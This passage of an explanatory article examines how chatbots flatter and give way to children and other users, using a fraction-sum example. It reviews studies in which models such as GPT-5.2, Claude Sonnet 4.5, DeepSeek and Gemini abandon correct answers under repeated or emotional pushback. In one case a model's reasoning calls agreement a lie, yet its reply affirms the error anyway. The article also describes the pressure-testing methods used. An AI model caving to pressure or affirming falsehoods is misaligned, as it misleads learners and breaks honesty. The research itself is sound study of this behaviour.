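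In the third reply, the chatbot praises only the part of the method that can be saved. Its closing question also helps reveal whether the child is still making the mistake, because a child who still adds the bottom numbers will answer 2/5, and the chatbot can then try again. Adding a pizza emoji wouldn't make the praise less accurate or the question less useful.

A current chatbot is unlikely to send the first reply, because this sum is easy for it. Even GPT-4.1 nano rarely moved towards answers that it considered very implausible. A chatbot is more likely to soften its correction. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent assessments of people's opinions with their replies to those people. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that disagreed in the assessment often partly agreed in the reply, but rarely or never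 fully agreed. These were opinions in online posts, which leave more room for partial agreement than a sum does.

### Pupils who argue back

Some pupils won't accept the correction. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, built a test for this situation called EduFrameTrap. It has 360 misconceptions from mathematics, economics, computer science and three natural sciences, each with three kinds of pressure and three levels of pupil confidence. A pupil could apply all three kinds of pressure when disputing the fraction sum.

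| Pressure | How it works | What the ten-year-old might write |
|---|---|---|
| Change of context | The pupil defends the mistake with an idea that is valid elsewhere | "I scored 1 penalty out of 3 and then 1 out of 4, and that's 2 out of 7" |
| Authority | The pupil cites notes, a book or a teacher | "My teacher wrote 2/7 on the board" |
| Saving face | The pupil asks for reassurance | "I tried really hard, please don't tell me I'm wrong" |

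The penalty example is the hardest to answer because the child is right about it. Two goals from seven penalties is a success rate of 2/7, but this is the rate over all the penalties, not the sum of the two separate rates. A chatbot that accepts 2/7 because the child's reasoning is valid has accepted the answer to a different question.

Kasneci and Kasneci tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with pupils' misconceptions and arguments written by language models. GPT-5.2 backed down comparatively rarely when the context changed, but more often in response to appeals to authority and requests for reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often backed down when the context changed. No real pupils took part, so the test doesn't show how often either model would mislead a class.

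Their standard for a tutor is "kind-but-correct". They discuss two objections, that blunt correction can put some learners off, so softening it may be good teaching, and that a tutor may have good reason to follow the class teacher's conventions. They accept both up to a point. A reply fails only if the pupil has pressed for agreement and the tutor then endorses the misconception or substantially blurs the correction. This standard is hard to apply because correcting a pupil tactfully and giving in politely can look alike. The researchers therefore used two judges and treated disagreements between them as a sign of how reliable the scores were.

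### Twenty-five replies

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M University and the University of Cincinnati tested what happens when a user keeps arguing. They used 100 questions that contain a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The questions come from a collection based on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

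1. The chatbot answered the question.
2. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored how firmly the answer held to the truth, from 4 (clearly rejects the false claim) to 0 (states it as a fact).
3. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 5, playing a confident but mistaken user, wrote a one-sentence objection. It could choose from 23 types of bad argument or simply disagree, and had to bring in something new each time.
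4. This continued until the chatbot scored 0 or had given 25 replies.

The published rates include questions that the chatbot got wrong at the start. Leaving those out gives the share of initially correct answers that each chatbot abandoned.

| Chatbot | Gave way by the fifth reply | Gave way by the 25th reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 91% |
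| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 97% |

These are high rates for recent models, especially since a softened answer didn't count as giving way. The second reply to the fraction sum would probably have scored 1.

In most of the cases where Tang and colleagues could read the model's written reasoning, that reasoning still contained the correct fact when the model accepted the wrong answer. DeepSeek, for example, correctly explained that sensors in the road detect metal, but accepted the wrong answer in its 12th reply. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, which the reply left out, so better knowledge of traffic lights wouldn't have prevented the error.

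Emotional appeals were the most effective. The chatbot gave a weaker answer right after 44% of them, compared with 22% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own arguments, so it may have used emotional ones when the chatbot was already wavering. Still, the result fits the trouble some warm models had with sad users.

A ten-year-old argues less persuasively than Claude Sonnet 5 with a list of fallacies. When the researchers used a fixed script of objections instead, DeepSeek's rate by the fifth reply fell from 50% to 20%, including questions it had got wrong from the start. Children may also just repeat themselves. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users repeatedly told seven models the same falsehood, such as that a square has five sides. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of replies, depending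 on the model. These figures count replies rather than whole conversations, so they aren't directly comparable with those above, but repetition alone seems to be weaker pressure.

Newer models may be better at keeping to a correct answer when users object. According to TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), researchers from the same two universities presented work on repeated pushback at EMNLP, a major conference on language AI, and the University of Cincinnati says that companies have made substantial changes since that study. TWiT's presenter, Mikah Sargent, then tried GPT-6. It kept saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia through three objections, and that 51 isn't prime (it is 3 × 17) through three more. It also kept to the facts when Sargent said he was getting frustrated, though two facts are a very small test. On a made-up quarrel between friends, it started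 with a firm verdict, but after two objections it gave one that held "only slightly".

*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) discusses a larger test with less reassuring results. In that test, reported by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers about the climate, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't give results for each model, so parents can't use it to choose one. In Illingworth's own 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only ChatGPT gave way. It stopped correcting him after he claimed to be a scientist. Few ten-year-olds will claim that, but many might say their answer came from a teacher.

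Most of these tests start a new conversation, but a homework app may keep information about a pupil for months. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that models tended to agree more when they had information about the user. With a stored user profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of excessive agreement rose by 45%.

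### Praise that is too strong

All three replies to the fraction sum contain praise. Psychologists have tested several kinds of praise on children of about that age, but the praise came from adults rather than chatbots.

In 2014, Eddie Brummelman and four colleagues published experiments on *inflated praise*, which adds an extreme word such as "incredibly". In one, 240 children, mostly between eight and 12, copied a Van Gogh painting of wild roses. Each child got a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing "incredibly beautiful" or just "beautiful", or didn't praise it at all. The children then chose whether to copy easy pictures or hard ones that might lead to mistakes but would teach them more. Inflated praise made children with low self-esteem less likely to choose the hard pictures, and children with high self-esteem more likely to choose them.

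Brummelman's explanation is that praise such as "incredibly beautiful" sets a standard that an insecure child is afraid of missing next time. In the other experiments, adults gave inflated praise especially to children with low self-esteem, the same children it seemed to discourage. A chatbot that answered "I'm so bad at maths" with superlatives would make the same mistake as those adults.

This single experiment had about 80 children per group and its effect depended on self-esteem, so it needs repeating on a larger scale. A later study by Brummelman and others followed 120 children and found that those whose parents used more inflated praise tended to have lower self-esteem afterwards. But the researchers didn't control how the parents praised, and parents may inflate their praise because they see their child losing confidence.

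### Praise for being clever

"You're so smart!" praises an ability. Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck ran the best-known experiments on such praise in 1998, with 412 American pupils aged ten to 12. The children solved some puzzles and were told they had done very well. Some were also told that they must be smart, and others that they must have worked hard. They all then did badly on much harder puzzles, before trying a set as easy as the first. On that last set, the children praised for being smart solved fewer puzzles than they had at the start, while those praised for effort solved more. Praise for intelligence also made children enjoy the puzzles less and made them more likely to exaggerate their scores when telling another child about them.

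Later results are mixed. Yue Li and Timothy Bates ran three studies with a total of 624 Chinese pupils of about the same age and concluded that praise for intelligence didn't harm performance. In 2017, Li Zhao and colleagues tested 300 Chinese children aged three and five in a guessing game. Children told they were smart cheated more than those told they did well this time or those given no praise. It is therefore doubtful that praise for intelligence harms test scores, but there is some support for the idea that children told they are smart will take shortcuts to keep looking smart.

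Mueller and Dweck praised children and then made them fail. A chatbot that says "You're so smart!" to a child who answers 2/7 to the fraction sum sets up the same sequence, since the teacher will mark the answer wrong the next day. Even when the answer is right, the child learns nothing about fractions from the compliment. It would be sensible to leave the compliment out, since it has no proven benefit over "Yes, and you remembered to make the pieces the same size".

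"Great question!" is less worrying because it describes the question rather than the child and isn't inflated, so neither set of experiments is evidence against it. "Amazing question!" is closer to the inflated praise in the painter's note. The main drawback of both phrases is that if a chatbot uses one every time, the child can't tell which questions were good. Either phrase may also delay a correction. If a child asks why 1/3 + 1/4 makes 2/7, the chatbot should probably start by saying that it doesn't.

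Adults apparently don't discount praise from a machine much, though children may. In 1997, B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 students play a guessing game with a computer that praised some of them for their suggestions. Students who knew the praise was unrelated to their suggestions still felt better and thought more of their own performance than those who got no praise. In a preprint reported by PsyPost, sycophantic chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average. Neither study tested children.

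### Coming back to a flattering chatbot

Agreement may also affect which chatbot people choose to use. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. The experiments were about personal conflicts, not facts. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which other people had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what the participant had done.

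Compared with people whose chatbot told them they were wrong, those who got the endorsing replies became surer that they were right, by about 25% in the live conversations, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. There was no neutral version, so the figures combine people's liking for approval with their dislike of criticism. A pupil who hears "Not quite" may feel some of that dislike too.

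One experiment also compared a warm, human-sounding style with a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no clear difference to whether people thought they were in the right. Cheng and colleagues infer that changing a chatbot's tone is unlikely to fix the problem. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which a friendly tone made adults accept more wrong answers. But those adults were judging facts they mostly didn't know, while Cheng's participants were judging behaviour, about which they could have their own views. Tone may matter more when readers have little other basis for judging an answer, as is often the case for a child learning a new topic in mathematics.

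The preference for agreement gives companies a bad incentive, as the withdrawal of GPT-4o showed. If pupils behaved like Cheng's participants, a homework app that accepted 2/7 would get better ratings that evening than one that explained twelfths. Schoolwork has a safeguard that quarrels and questions asked out of curiosity lack, because a teacher may mark it. A child whose sum is marked wrong has a reason to trust the app less, but only if the child remembers checking the answer there.
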